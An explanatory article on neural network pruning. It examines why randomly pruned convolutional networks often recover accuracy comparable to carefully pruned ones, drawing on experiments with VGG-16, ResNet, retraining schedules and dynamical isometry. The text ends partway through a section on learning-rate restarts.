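# Random Pruning and Lottery Tickets: Why Randomly Pruned Networks Can Match the Original

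## Pruning, retraining and what a pruned network inherits

Pruning removes parts of a neural network, usually to reduce the storage and computation it needs. The parts can be single weights or larger units, and most pruning methods include a rule for finding the ones that matter least. Researchers have proposed such rules since the late 1980s. In several settings, however, a network pruned at random and then trained does about as well as one pruned by a careful rule, and sometimes as well as the original. One explanation is plasticity, a network's ability to regain accuracy through further training after losing some of its parts. Another possible explanation is that the rule's exact choices never mattered much, and that a pruned network's accuracy depends on broader properties, such as how many weights each layer keeps.

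### Weights, filters and the usual pipeline

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. In a fully connected layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant, passed through a simple nonlinear function φ. This gives y = φ(Wx + b), where the entries of W are the weights. Training starts from random weights, called the initial weights. Each training step measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a small batch of examples, calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce this error, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step, and an epoch is one pass through all the training examples.

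Fully connected layers are poorly suited to images. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* that a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains over 150,000 numbers, and connecting each of them to a hidden layer would take millions of weights. Convolutional layers instead use filters, which are small blocks of weights, often covering 3 by 3 pixels. A filter slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, using the same weights every time. Its outputs form a new image-like map, called a channel.

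In a layer with 64 incoming channels, 128 filters and 3-by-3 kernels, each filter has one kernel per incoming channel, which makes 576 weights per filter and 73,728 in the layer. Removing one filter removes its 576 weights and its output channel. As *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) explains, every filter in the next layer then also loses the kernel that applied to that channel.

Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, surveyed 81 papers and traced nearly all their methods to one procedure. Researchers train the dense network, meaning the original with nothing removed, until it converges. They then score each weight or filter and remove those with the lowest scores. This reduces accuracy, so they train the network again. Some methods prune once, while others alternate between pruning and retraining, removing a little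 more each time. Magnitude pruning uses one of the simplest scores, the absolute value of the weight. Fine-tuning is retraining that continues from the trained weights, traditionally at a low learning rate.

This pipeline is more than thirty years old, according to *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2023), and is still in use. *SPRUNN* (2026) follows it and prunes only after training ends, on the grounds that a weight that looks dispensable halfway through might become important after further updates.

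Pruning at initialization removes weights while they are still random, then trains only those that remain. Its appeal is that it can reduce the computation needed for training. Pruning after training reduces only the computation needed to run the network, because the large network must be trained first.

### Masks, layer densities and structure

A mask m is a list of zeros and ones, one per weight. Multiplying it with the weights w entry by entry gives the pruned network's weights, m * w. Suppose a layer has four trained weights and magnitude pruning removes half of them:

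- w = (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −0.5)
- m = (1, 0, 0, 1)
- m * w = (0.8, 0, 0, −0.5)

Sparsity is the share of weights removed, or one minus the mean of the mask. Density is the share kept. Here both are 50%. Retraining normally doesn't change the mask. In *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruned intrusion detectors, the mask also blocks updates to removed weights, so they stay at zero throughout fine-tuning.

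Magnitude pruning needs a threshold, and the choice of threshold affects each layer's density, the share of weights it keeps, which matters later. Separate thresholds can remove the same share of weights from every layer, but a single threshold for the whole network may remove more from some layers than from others. If we add a second layer with weights (0.05, 0.2, −0.07, 0.02) to the example and remove half of all eight weights by one common threshold, the first layer keeps three of its four weights and the second keeps one, giving densities of 75% and 25%.

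Removing individual weights is called unstructured pruning. The network keeps its shape but has many scattered zeros, which ordinary hardware and software do not skip efficiently. Structured pruning removes whole filters or channels, leaving a smaller ordinary network that runs faster without special support. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) also describes semi-structured schemes, such as requiring at least two zeros in every four consecutive weights, a pattern that some Nvidia chips can use to run faster.

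Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) observe in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* that if a person orders the removal of half the channels in every layer, the resulting architecture is the same whichever channels are removed. The pruning rule then determines only which trained filters survive. A rule that ranks channels across the whole network also determines the layer sizes.

### Three procedures called random pruning

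"Random pruning" can refer to quite different procedures. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (Li, Adamczewski and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three for channels, and the same distinctions apply to single weights.

Fully random pruning selects what to remove at random from the whole network, with no constraint on any layer. Constrained random pruning first fixes a pruning ratio for each layer, perhaps based on earlier experience, and then selects at random within the layer. Li and colleagues study a procedure that instead sets each layer's ratio at random and uses a criterion, such as the size of a filter's weights, to decide which channels to remove. They sample many combinations of ratios, keep those that meet a target for computation, and look for the best. This is closer to a random search over layer sizes than to random removal.

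When single weights are pruned, fully random pruning is very close to constrained random pruning with equal ratios. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) note in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* that random scores prune every layer to roughly the same sparsity. If each weight has an 80% chance of removal, a layer of 100,000 weights keeps 20,000 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 126. A layer has far fewer filters than weights, so the proportion kept varies more when filters are pruned. A layer of 64 filters that loses each with probability one half keeps 32 on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and can by chance end up noticeably thinner than its neighbours.

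Fully random pruning is a weak baseline. A method that beats it may keep better weights, or it may only distribute the pruning better across layers. Comparing the method with constrained random pruning that uses the same layer ratios can distinguish these explanations.

### Four ingredients and their controls

A pruned network can inherit four things from the dense one: the trained values of its weights, their initial values, the layer sizes or densities, and the exact positions of the surviving connections. Each can be removed in a control experiment. If accuracy does not drop, the network did not need what was removed.

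Fine-tuning in the four-weight example starts from (0.8, 0, 0, −0.5), where the two nonzero weights keep their trained values. Training from scratch replaces those two weights with new random numbers before training the pruned network. For structured pruning, Wang and colleagues recommend building the small network directly instead of zeroing out filters in the large one. Standard initialization schemes set the spread of the random weights according to the layer's shape, so the remaining weights in a large layer with zeroed filters would get the wrong spread.

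Now suppose the four weights had the initial values (0.4, 0.2, −0.3, −0.1) before training. Rewinding resets the surviving weights to these values, which gives (0.4, 0, 0, −0.1). Although the initial values were drawn at random, they are central to the lottery ticket hypothesis. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) claims that a dense network contains a subnetwork whose particular initial weights let it match the whole network when trained alone. The control is to reinitialize the subnetwork, which means keeping the mask but drawing fresh values from the same distribution before training.

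Reinitializing a pruned network and training it from scratch are mechanically the same operation, but the results are compared with different baselines. Training from scratch is compared with fine-tuning from the trained weights, and reinitializing is compared with training the same mask from its original initial weights. A pruned network could match one baseline and fall far short of the other. In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe a milder variant of reinitializing that keeps the mask and permutes the surviving values within each layer.

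Shuffling the mask within each layer tests whether the exact positions of the kept weights matter. The mask (1, 0, 0, 1) might become (0, 1, 0, 1), which still keeps two weights of four but connects different neurons. Su and colleagues call this layerwise rearranging, and Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, call it layerwise shuffling. Shuffling also changes which values are kept, so it doesn't isolate the effect of position. In the example, the initial weights become (0, 0.2, 0, −0.1). This is a serious problem in a trained network, where shuffling would discard large trained weights and keep small ones. When whole filters are pruned and the network is trained from scratch, position mostly stops mattering, because the pruned network inherits only the number of filters in each layer.

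The effect of layer densities is the hardest to isolate. Su and colleagues point out that shuffling a mask across the entire network is basically the same as fully random pruning. This destroys both the layer densities and the exact positions, so it can't separate their effects. A more informative test compares a mask shuffled within layers to a random mask with different layer ratios but the same overall sparsity. Both have random positions, so a difference in accuracy points to the ratios.

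| Inherited ingredient | Control that removes it | What the control preserves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained values | Training from scratch: new random weights in place of trained ones | Layer sizes or densities, and the mask if there is one |
| Initial values | Reinitializing: a fresh draw in place of the original initial weights | The mask, and so layer densities and positions |
| Layer sizes or densities | Changing the layer ratios | Overall sparsity |
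| Exact positions | Shuffling the mask within each layer | Layer densities |

### Benchmarks and the meaning of "comparable"

Most experiments on these questions use image classification. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet, in the version that pruning papers normally use, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and is a far harder test. VGG networks stack plain convolutional layers, and the 16 in VGG-16 is the number of layers with weights. ResNet networks have shortcut connections that add a block's input to its output, which makes deep networks easier to train.

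Saying that a pruned network performs "comparably" means little without naming the baseline, which could be the dense network, a competing pruning method, a random mask, or the same small network trained from scratch. For example, random pruning can match every competing method at some sparsity while all of them perform worse than the dense network. Many papers make only one of these comparisons. Blalock and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the papers they surveyed did not compare their results with any earlier pruning method. *A Comprehensive Study of Structural Pruning for Vision Models* (2024) argues that a comparison between only the original and the pruned network is hard to interpret, because accuracy, size and computation all change at once.

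Even the accuracy of the unpruned network can vary between papers. Wang and colleagues cite two pruning papers from the same period whose unpruned VGG-16 networks had the correct ImageNet label among their five best guesses 88.44% and 89.9% of the time. To get around this, authors often report the drop from their own starting accuracy, but a drop from a weaker network is not quite comparable to an equal drop from a stronger one.

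The amount removed matters at least as much. Frankle and colleagues divide sparsities into three ranges according to how pruning affects a given network's accuracy on a given dataset. At trivial sparsities, even random pruning at initialization reaches full accuracy. At matching sparsities, random pruning falls short, but their benchmark methods, which use information from the trained network, still reach full accuracy. At extreme sparsities, those methods fall short too. The percentages that separate these ranges vary with the network and dataset. The VGG-19 that Frankle and Carbin trained on CIFAR-10 has 20 million weights and their small ResNet has 274,000, so removing 90% leaves about two million weights in the VGG-19 and 27,000 in the ResNet. The share of weights removed also isn't the same as the share of computation saved, because applying a filter to a large feature map takes more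 computation than applying a filter of the same size to a small one.

Wang and colleagues argue that a pruning method should be credited only for what happens in the pruning step, so competing methods must start from the same trained network and retrain on the same schedule, including the learning rate. Most papers they reviewed kept only the starting network the same.

Training from scratch raises the further problem of how long to train the small network, which has had no earlier training. Liu and colleagues use two rules. One gives the small network as many epochs as the dense network had, and the other gives it roughly as much computation. Their dense ImageNet networks train for 90 epochs, so a pruned network that needs half the computation per epoch gets 90 epochs under the first rule and 180 under the second. Wang and colleagues' version of the second rule also counts the fine-tuning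 that the pruned competitor received, so 20 epochs of fine-tuning would raise the total to 200. The extra epochs are easier to justify when someone would have to train the dense network specially than when a trained one is available to download.

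## Removing filters at random from a trained network

By 2017 researchers had several rules for choosing which filters to remove from a trained convolutional network. A network that had lost up to half its filters usually came close to its old accuracy after fine-tuning, and the inventors of each rule credited the rule. In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) found that removing filters at random worked about as well as most of these rules. They concluded that accuracy returns because deep convolutional networks are inherently plastic, and that the choice of rule matters little. An extended version, *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018), adds experiments.

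### The procedure and the competing criteria

Most of the experiments use VGG-16, whose 13 convolutional layers have between 64 and 512 filters each. These layers hold about a tenth of the network's weights but do about 99% of its computation, so removing filters mainly saves running time.

Mittal and colleagues pruned eleven of the 13 layers, working from the output side towards the input:

1. Score every filter in the highest layer not yet pruned.
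2. Remove the 25%, 50% or 75% with the lowest scores.
3. Fine-tune the network for one epoch, then move to the layer below.
4. After pruning the lowest layer, fine-tune the whole network for 12 epochs on a random tenth of the ImageNet training images.

A tenth of ImageNet is about 130,000 images, so the last step amounts to only 1.2 passes through the full dataset. The second step reduces computation by more than the percentage of filters removed. A layer that loses half its filters and also receives half as many channels needs a quarter of the computation, and if both are cut by 75%, it needs a sixteenth.

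The experiments compare random removal with six ways of scoring a filter:

- The l1-norm is the sum of the absolute values of the filter's weights. Filters with small weights tend to produce small outputs.
- Mean activation is the filter's average output over the training images.
- The average percentage of zeros (APoZ) is the share of the filter's outputs that equal zero. VGG-16 replaces every negative output with zero, so this share can be large, and a large share counts against the filter.
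- Entropy measures how much the filter's average output varies from image to image. It equals −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of images whose average output falls in the j-th of several bins. A filter that responds identically to every image scores zero.
- Scaled entropy is entropy multiplied by mean activation, which penalises filters whose output varies but stays weak.
- Sensitivity is the average size of the error's gradient with respect to the filter's weights, and so measures how strongly small changes to the filter affect the error.

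Random removal and every criterion remove the same share of filters from each layer, so all the pruned networks have identical layer sizes. Li and colleagues classify this experiment as constrained random pruning.

### Accuracy after fine-tuning

The unpruned VGG-16 classifies 69.9% of ImageNet test images correctly. The table gives the corresponding percentages for the pruned networks. The last column comes from a separate run in which the final fine-tuning used all the training data.

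| Criterion | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed, all data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 65.0 | 56.9 | 41.5 | 67.0 |
| l1-norm | 66.7 | 59.3 | 43.6 | 67.6 |
| Mean activation | 65.2 | 57.0 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| APoZ | 64.7 | 56.4 | 42.2 | 67.1 |
| Entropy | 64.1 | 54.9 | 40.5 | 66.4 |
| Scaled entropy | 63.7 | 55.0 | 40.1 | 66.3 |
| Sensitivity | 63.6 | 54.3 | 37.9 | 66.6 |

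Random removal comes third of seven methods in every column, behind the l1-norm and, by less than one point, either mean activation or APoZ, although Mittal and colleagues write that only the l1-norm beats it. The order of the middle places means little, because the gaps are small and the paper gives one figure per method without reporting how much results vary over repeated random draws. The l1-norm's lead of about two points with limited data is more consistent.

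Random pruning lowers accuracy by 4.9 points when 25% of the filters are removed, 13 points at 50% and 28.4 points at 75%. At every level, it does about as well as the other pruning methods. Fine-tuning on all the data reduces the loss at 50% to 2.9 points and the l1-norm's lead over random pruning from 2.4 points to 0.6. The extra data therefore raised the randomly pruned network's accuracy by ten points, about four times the largest gap between random and l1-norm pruning in the table. Mittal and colleagues say that a network that has lost 90% of its filters could hardly recover.

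On ResNet-50, they compared random removal only with the l1-norm. Each of the network's 16 blocks has three convolutional layers, and the third must keep its number of channels so that its output can be added to the shortcut. They therefore pruned either the first layer of each block or the first two. With one layer per block pruned, the random networks reached 72.2%, 68.3% and 61.7% accuracy at the three pruning levels, against 71.4%, 67.7% and 61.0% for the l1-norm. With two layers pruned, they reached 69.6%, 63.7% and 51.8%, against 69.1%, 63.3% and 51.4%. The l1-norm therefore lost the advantage it had on VGG-16. Even the best pruned network was 2.3 points below the unpruned ResNet-50's 74.5%, although all of the pruned networks were fine-tuned on only a tenth of the data.

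*ThiNet* (2017) had already used random selection as a baseline. It introduced a filter-pruning method that keeps the channels that best reproduce the next layer's output. The schedule was much the same, with one epoch of training after each layer was pruned and 12 at the end. In tests on photographs of 200 bird species, random selection sometimes beat the l1-norm and APoZ, but its accuracy was very low once every layer had been pruned. *ThiNet* called random selection "not robust" and unsuitable for practical use.

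The amount of retraining may explain the disagreement. The bird dataset has 5,994 training images, so the network processes about 72,000 images in 12 epochs, compared with about 1.6 million in the final stage of the VGG-16 experiment on ImageNet. The experiments also differ in other ways, including that the bird tests used VGG-16 without its fully connected layers. When Mittal and colleagues followed ThiNet's ImageNet procedure but chose half the filters at random, their network reached 68%, compared with 69% for ThiNet.

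### The brain-injury analogy and its four tests

Mittal and colleagues compare pruning to a brain injury and fine-tuning to the treatment that follows. A human brain can recover from considerable damage, and if an injury destroys only redundant tissue, recovery should be quick and complete with little treatment. By the same reasoning, a criterion that really finds unimportant filters should do well on four measures:

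- initial damage, the accuracy lost before any fine-tuning
- final recovery, the accuracy reached after fine-tuning
- speed, the number of fine-tuning iterations needed
- data, the number of training examples needed

Comparing final accuracy alone could hide a practical advantage. Someone who has only a few minutes for fine-tuning, or few labelled images, would want the pruning criterion that does less damage at the start.

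In most VGG-16 layers, removing filters at random reduced accuracy immediately after pruning no more than the other criteria did. In the first four layers, the l1-norm did less damage. Nearly all the pruned networks, including the randomly pruned ones, reached their best accuracy after about two epochs of training on a tenth of the data. Training on the full dataset helped networks pruned at random and by the l1-norm recover further, and neither method needed more data than the other.

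Mittal and colleagues suggest that the first four layers are sensitive to pruning because they have so few filters (64, 64, 128 and 128). They advise against pruning these layers because, they argue, the savings are small relative to the accuracy lost. The absolute savings are still sizable, since these layers apply their filters to large feature maps and account for about 31% of the multiplications in VGG-16's convolutional layers for a standard 224-by-224 image.

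The l1-norm's advantage in early layers isn't general either. For the bird experiments, *ThiNet* reports accuracy after 60% of the first layer's filters were removed, before fine-tuning. It was 41.0% with the l1-norm, 51.3% with random selection and 68.2% with ThiNet's own selection rule. Adjusting the surviving weights to reproduce the next layer's output raised the last figure to 70.8%. So a criterion can cause much less initial damage than random selection, but the l1-norm can cause more.

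### Which layers have to be retrained

If a network recovers through retraining, holding some layers fixed should show where the recovery happens. The extended version of the study does this with VGG-16. Retraining every layer gives 67%, the same figure as randomly removing half the filters and using all the data.

| Layers retrained after each pruning step | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Fully connected layers only | 8% |
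| The pruned layer and its immediate neighbours | 57.9% |
| Convolutional layers only | 66.2% |
| All layers | 67% |

Retraining only the fully connected layers can't compensate for the pruned filters, even though these layers hold about nine-tenths of VGG-16's weights. With the convolutional layers frozen, each pruning step degrades the features that reach the fully connected layers, and after eleven steps the features carry too little information for accurate classification. If only the convolutional layers are retrained, the network loses less than one point of accuracy, because they can learn to produce features that suit the unchanged fully connected layers.

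Retraining only the neighbouring layers fails for a different reason, according to the paper. When the layer above the pruned one adapts, its output changes, so every layer after it would have to adapt too.

Freezing the damaged layers can also make the pruning criterion matter a great deal. In *Artificial Structure Function Search*, Illeperuma, Pina and colleagues (2026) removed 70% of several small image networks in one step and then retrained only the output layer. On CIFAR-10, their six-layer convolutional network lost no accuracy when pruned with their own method, which scores filters by how they relate to activity patterns in the output layer. It lost 6, 22 and 64 points with three earlier methods.

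Part of this difference may come from layer sizes, because Illeperuma and colleagues searched over separate thresholds for each layer in their own method. The methods also saved different amounts of computation. Still, a range of 64 points is far wider than in the VGG-16 experiments with full retraining, where the criteria never differed by more than six points. A good criterion seems to help most when the pruned layers cannot adapt.

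### Object detection and smaller sets of classes

A pruned network might recover on its original task and still be a worse starting point for a new one. To check this, Mittal and colleagues used pruned VGG-16 networks as the base of Faster R-CNN, a system that locates and labels objects in photographs. They trained the system on Pascal VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 images with 20 types of object. The usual measure is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the system finds more objects and labels them correctly.

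Random pruning again roughly matched the other methods when the pruned network was used as the base of Faster R-CNN, and at 25% it nearly matched the original. Faster R-CNN reached 0.66 with an unpruned base and 0.647, 0.600 and 0.505 with a randomly pruned base at the three pruning levels. Pruning by l1-norm gave 0.628, 0.608 and 0.520, which is worse than random at 25% and slightly better at the higher levels.

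They also pruned a fully trained Faster R-CNN directly. Removing half the filters at random lowered mAP from 0.66 to 0.648 and raised the speed from 7.5 to 13 frames per second. Removing 75% raised the speed to 16 frames per second, but mAP fell to 0.530. No other result at 50% pruning in the study came as close to matching the original network. But they report no results for another pruning criterion here, so it is unclear whether choosing the filters carefully would have done better.

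Mittal and colleagues also pruned and fine-tuned VGG-16 for only the 52 ImageNet classes that correspond to Pascal VOC's 20 object types. They added a criterion that scores each filter by its effect on the error for those classes. Using class information did not improve the choice of filters here. At the three pruning levels tested, the new criterion gave accuracies of 85.7%, 79.5% and 65.5%, compared with 85.9%, 82.0% and 69.2% for random removal. The l1-norm, which ignores the classes, did best at all three levels, with 72.9% at the highest pruning level.

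### Later comparisons of pruning criteria

Four years later, Li and colleagues compared six criteria on ImageNet under a common fine-tuning schedule of at least 25 epochs. No criterion was consistently best. When they cut ResNet-18's computation roughly in half, the six error rates lay between 34.5% and 35.3%, compared with 30.2% for the unpruned network. As with VGG-16, the methods performed similarly to one another but worse than the original. Their procedure randomises the layer sizes, not the choice of filters, so it doesn't test random filters directly.

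Agreement among pruning criteria is weak evidence if they all keep nearly the same filters. *Convolution-Weight-Distribution Assumption* (2020) reports rank correlations above 0.9 in most convolutional layers between several criteria based on the size of a filter's weights. This objection applies less to random selection, which ignores the ranking, but a random choice still overlaps with a careful one. Removing half of a layer's filters at random keeps, on average, half of the filters that the l1-norm would have kept. Removing the highest-ranked filters would therefore be a harsher test.

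*A Comprehensive Study of Structural Pruning for Vision Models* includes random removal in a benchmark with fixed fine-tuning settings. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the unpruned ResNet-50 scores 78.4%. Random pruning comes close to this, at least at moderate levels, scoring 78.0%, 77.4% and 76.1% when it reduces computation by factors of two, four and eight. It ranks seventh of 12 criteria at the first two levels and third at the last, where its network has 3.0 million weights, less than half as many as the two networks ranked above it.

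The benchmark's results are very different for a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. The small version tested on ImageNet has an accuracy of 78.6% unpruned. With half the original computation, random removal gives 68.8% and ranks second of nine methods. With a third, it gives 44.7% and ranks last, while removal by l1-norm gives 63.1%. With a quarter, random removal gives 27.7% and l1-norm gives 60.0%.

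Random removal left fewer weights than the l1-norm at both of these levels, and only about half as many at a quarter of the computation, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the results show that random pruning doesn't always match careful criteria after retraining. They also show that poor recovery doesn't always affect all methods about equally, as it did in the VGG-16 experiments at 75%.

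### From equal recovery to plasticity

For VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the choice among the tested criteria has little effect on the final accuracy if every layer loses the same share of its filters and all layers are retrained afterwards. Similar accuracy under different criteria does not establish that plasticity is the reason the networks recover.

The initial-damage test poses a difficulty for the plasticity explanation. In most VGG-16 layers, random removal did no more damage than the scoring rules. Two equally damaged networks given the same retraining will probably end up about equal, however much accuracy retraining restores, so the simplest reading is that the rules failed to find the unimportant filters. Plasticity is more useful for explaining cases where the damage is unequal but the results even out, as seems to have happened in the first four layers, where random removal did more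 damage at first.

*ThiNet* may be another case. After pruning and fine-tuning on ImageNet, its networks were 1.5 points more accurate than the original with ThiNet's selection rule and 1.0 point more accurate with the l1-norm. In the bird tests, pruning the first layer with these two rules had caused initial accuracy losses that differed by 27 points. The datasets are different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

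The VGG-16 comparison is also hard to interpret because every network inherited both the same layer sizes and a share of the trained filters, and either could have helped it recover. ThiNet's inventors point to distributed representations, in which each concept involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts, so a random selection of channels may retain some information about everything. If so, the trained network was already redundant before pruning, and retraining has less to rebuild. Mittal and colleagues also trained a half-width VGG-16 from scratch, and it did worse than a pruned network of the same size, which gives some support to the idea that trained filters help.

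The extended study also tested removing half the filters across the eleven layers while taking a larger share from the large layers. The first layer kept 59 of its 64 filters, and the 512-filter layers kept 185 each. Accuracy rose from 67.0% to 67.6%. The gain is small, as the study notes, but it equals the gain from selecting filters by l1-norm instead of at random. In this network, the number of filters removed from each layer mattered about as much as which filters were removed.

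They also tried averaging neighbouring pairs of filters instead of dropping one from each pair. The retrained network reached only 65.8%, about 1.2 points less than with random removal, even though the averages might have preserved something of both filters. Retraining evidently does not repair every kind of damage. Intact filters seem to make a better starting point than blends of two filters that may have nothing in common.

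Finally, they looked at how fine-tuning changes the filters in the eleventh layer. Keeping the half with the largest l1-norms produces a lopsided distribution of sizes, and fine-tuning moved it back towards a bell shape. A random half had a bell-shaped distribution before and after fine-tuning. They take this as a sign that the l1-norm may not be the best criterion, because the network ends up with the distribution that random selection would have given. That inference is doubtful, since the l1-norm network was slightly more accurate, but the shift shows that fine-tuning altered the surviving filters enough to undo part of the selection.

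## How retraining restores the lost accuracy

Mittal and colleagues called the recovery they saw in VGG-16 and ResNet-50 "plasticity." *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the word differently, for a network's ability to keep learning as its tasks change. Retraining follows the same procedure as ordinary training, so a pruned network's recovery must depend on the condition pruning leaves it in and how fast training can improve it from there. The learning rate matters a great deal, sometimes more than the choice of which filters to prune.

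### What a missing filter does to the other layers

Pruning and retraining affect the network in four steps:

1. The removed filter's channel disappears, so every sum in the next layer that included it changes. Later layers then receive inputs unlike those they saw in training, and the errors build up with depth.
2. The network's outputs get worse, which produces a larger error.
3. The gradient of that error travels back through the surviving weights. It has fewer paths to follow, so early layers may receive a weaker signal.
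4. Training adjusts the surviving weights, and some of them take over work that the removed filter did.

Suppose a neuron computes 0.5a + 0.5b, where a and b come from two filters that respond almost identically. On an image where both equal 2, the neuron's output is 2. Removing b cuts it to 1. If the error is half the squared difference from the old output, its gradient with respect to the weight on a is (1 − 2) × 2 = −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the weight from 0.5 to 0.7 and the output from 1 to 1.4. Every step closes 40% of the remaining gap, so five steps close more than 90% of it.

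With a learning rate of 0.001, each step closes only 0.4% of the gap, so the same repair takes 575 steps. It also takes 575 steps at the original rate of 0.1 if a is 0.2 instead of 2 and the target shrinks to match. For this neuron, making the signal ten times weaker slows learning as much as making the learning rate a hundred times smaller.

Pruning can make signals much weaker as they pass through a deep network. A sum of n independent terms with random signs has a typical size proportional to √n. If each layer keeps a fifth of its neurons, each neuron in the next layer adds up a fifth as many terms, and its output shrinks to √0.2, or about 45%, of its former size. After six such layers, about 0.8% is left. Gradients shrink in the same way during backpropagation. This calculation is only a rough guide, because trained weights are not independent random numbers, and a rule that keeps the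 large ones weakens signals less. It also leaves out two features of ResNets: normalization layers, which rescale each channel, and shortcuts, which carry signals past the pruned layers.

The example assumes that a can replace b. If b detected a feature that no surviving filter detects, reweighting cannot restore it, so filters in earlier layers have to change. This fits the result that VGG-16 barely recovered when only its fully connected layers were retrained.

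### Dynamical isometry

The Jacobian of a network is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. Its singular values are the factors by which the network stretches or shrinks small input changes in different directions. Backpropagation multiplies gradients by the transpose of this matrix, which has the same singular values. Dynamical isometry is the condition that all the singular values are close to 1. Signals passing forwards and gradients passing backwards then stay roughly the same size, so even very deep networks can learn.

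*Dynamical Isometry* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2021) tracked the mean singular value of small networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Pruning lowered the mean, and heavier pruning lowered it further. Retraining raised it again without any special treatment.

Their main test used a network of seven fully connected layers with no nonlinear functions, because one can restore isometry exactly only in such a network. They removed the neurons with the smallest l1-norms. In some runs they then replaced each layer's weight matrix W with an orthogonal matrix, which doesn't change the length of any vector. To find this matrix, they factored W into an orthogonal matrix Q and a triangular matrix R, and kept Q with some signs adjusted. The unpruned network classifies 92.77% of the digits correctly, and the table shows the same percentage for the pruned networks after retraining.

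| Retraining | 80% removed, rate 0.001 | 80% removed, rate 0.01 | 90% removed, rate 0.001 | 90% removed, rate 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 epochs | 90.54 | 91.36 | 87.59 | 87.81 |
| 900 epochs | 92.54 | 91.64 | 90.44 | 87.83 |
| Orthogonal weights, 90 epochs | 92.77 | 92.79 | 92.72 | 92.77 |

Seven consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single matrix, so a much narrower network can compute the same function as long as every layer keeps at least ten neurons, one per digit. The last row shows that the pruned network could still reach full accuracy. Pruning had made it slower to train, and the 90 epochs used to train the original network were not enough to get there.

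The account fits the small learning rate better than the large one. At 90% pruning, training for ten times as many epochs at a rate of 0.01 raised accuracy by 0.02 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger rate may have destroyed inherited knowledge, but they did not consistently see this pattern in other networks.

The repair does not carry over to more realistic networks either. With a nonlinear function after each layer, the unpruned seven-layer network reached 98.16%. After 90% pruning and 900 epochs at the larger learning rate, it reached 94.93%, and orthogonal weights lowered this to 94.28%. Orthogonal weights raised the accuracy of a small pruned convolutional network from 95.37% to 96.26%, still below its unpruned accuracy of 99.16%. Slow training therefore accounts for some of the lost accuracy, but these networks were still several points below their unpruned accuracy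 after 900 epochs.

### Fine-tuning and rewinding

Training usually starts at a high learning rate and lowers it in stages. The traditional argument for fine-tuning at the lowest rate is that a trained network is already close to a good solution, and large steps would undo what it has learned. *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning* (Renda, Frankle and Carbin, 2020) tested this practice against two alternatives. All three methods retrain for t epochs.

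| Method | Starting values of the surviving weights | Learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | Final trained values | The last and lowest rate of the original training, held fixed |
| Weight rewinding | Values from t epochs before the end of training | The schedule of the last t epochs, repeated |
| Learning-rate rewinding | Final trained values | The schedule of the last t epochs, repeated |

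"Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning" trains a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 for 182 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 until epoch 91, 0.01 until epoch 136, and 0.001 after that. If retraining lasts 91 epochs, fine-tuning uses 0.001 throughout, while weight rewinding and learning-rate rewinding both start with 45 epochs at 0.01. If retraining lasts 30 epochs, learning-rate rewinding is the same as fine-tuning, because the last 30 epochs of the original schedule all use 0.001.

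On two image datasets and a translation task, both kinds of rewinding generally beat fine-tuning when retraining took between 25% and 90% of the original training time. Learning-rate rewinding did as well as weight rewinding or slightly better. In a further control, rewinding the weights but keeping the low learning rate did slightly worse than fine-tuning. The benefit therefore comes from the learning rate, though Renda and colleagues left open why it helps.

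The best results in these experiments required a lot of computation. Each round of pruning removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights by magnitude, and was followed by retraining for the full original schedule. After eight rounds, a ResNet-50 had lost 83% of its weights but still matched the dense network's accuracy on ImageNet. This took 810 epochs, including the original 90. None of these experiments used random pruning.

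Mikler (2021), in *Reproducibility Study*, reimplemented the methods from the paper's description alone and got the same results on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-110 with 89.3% of its weights pruned reached 93.74% accuracy with learning-rate rewinding, 93.73% with weight rewinding and 93.32% with fine-tuning, against 94.29% for the dense network. But in a much wider ResNet with 11 million weights, learning-rate rewinding lowered accuracy after light pruning. The drop grew when Mikler pruned in many small rounds, because each restart did a little harm. A high learning rate can evidently lower accuracy when pruning has done little damage.

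### Random filters with a restarted learning rate

In *Network Pruning That Matters*, Le and Hua (2021) asked whether a better learning-rate schedule could make up for pruning filters at random. Their cyclic schedule raises the learning rate from a low value to a peak over the first tenth of retraining, then lowers it along a cosine curve to almost zero. The peak is usually the highest rate used in the original training, or a tenth of that when retraining is short.

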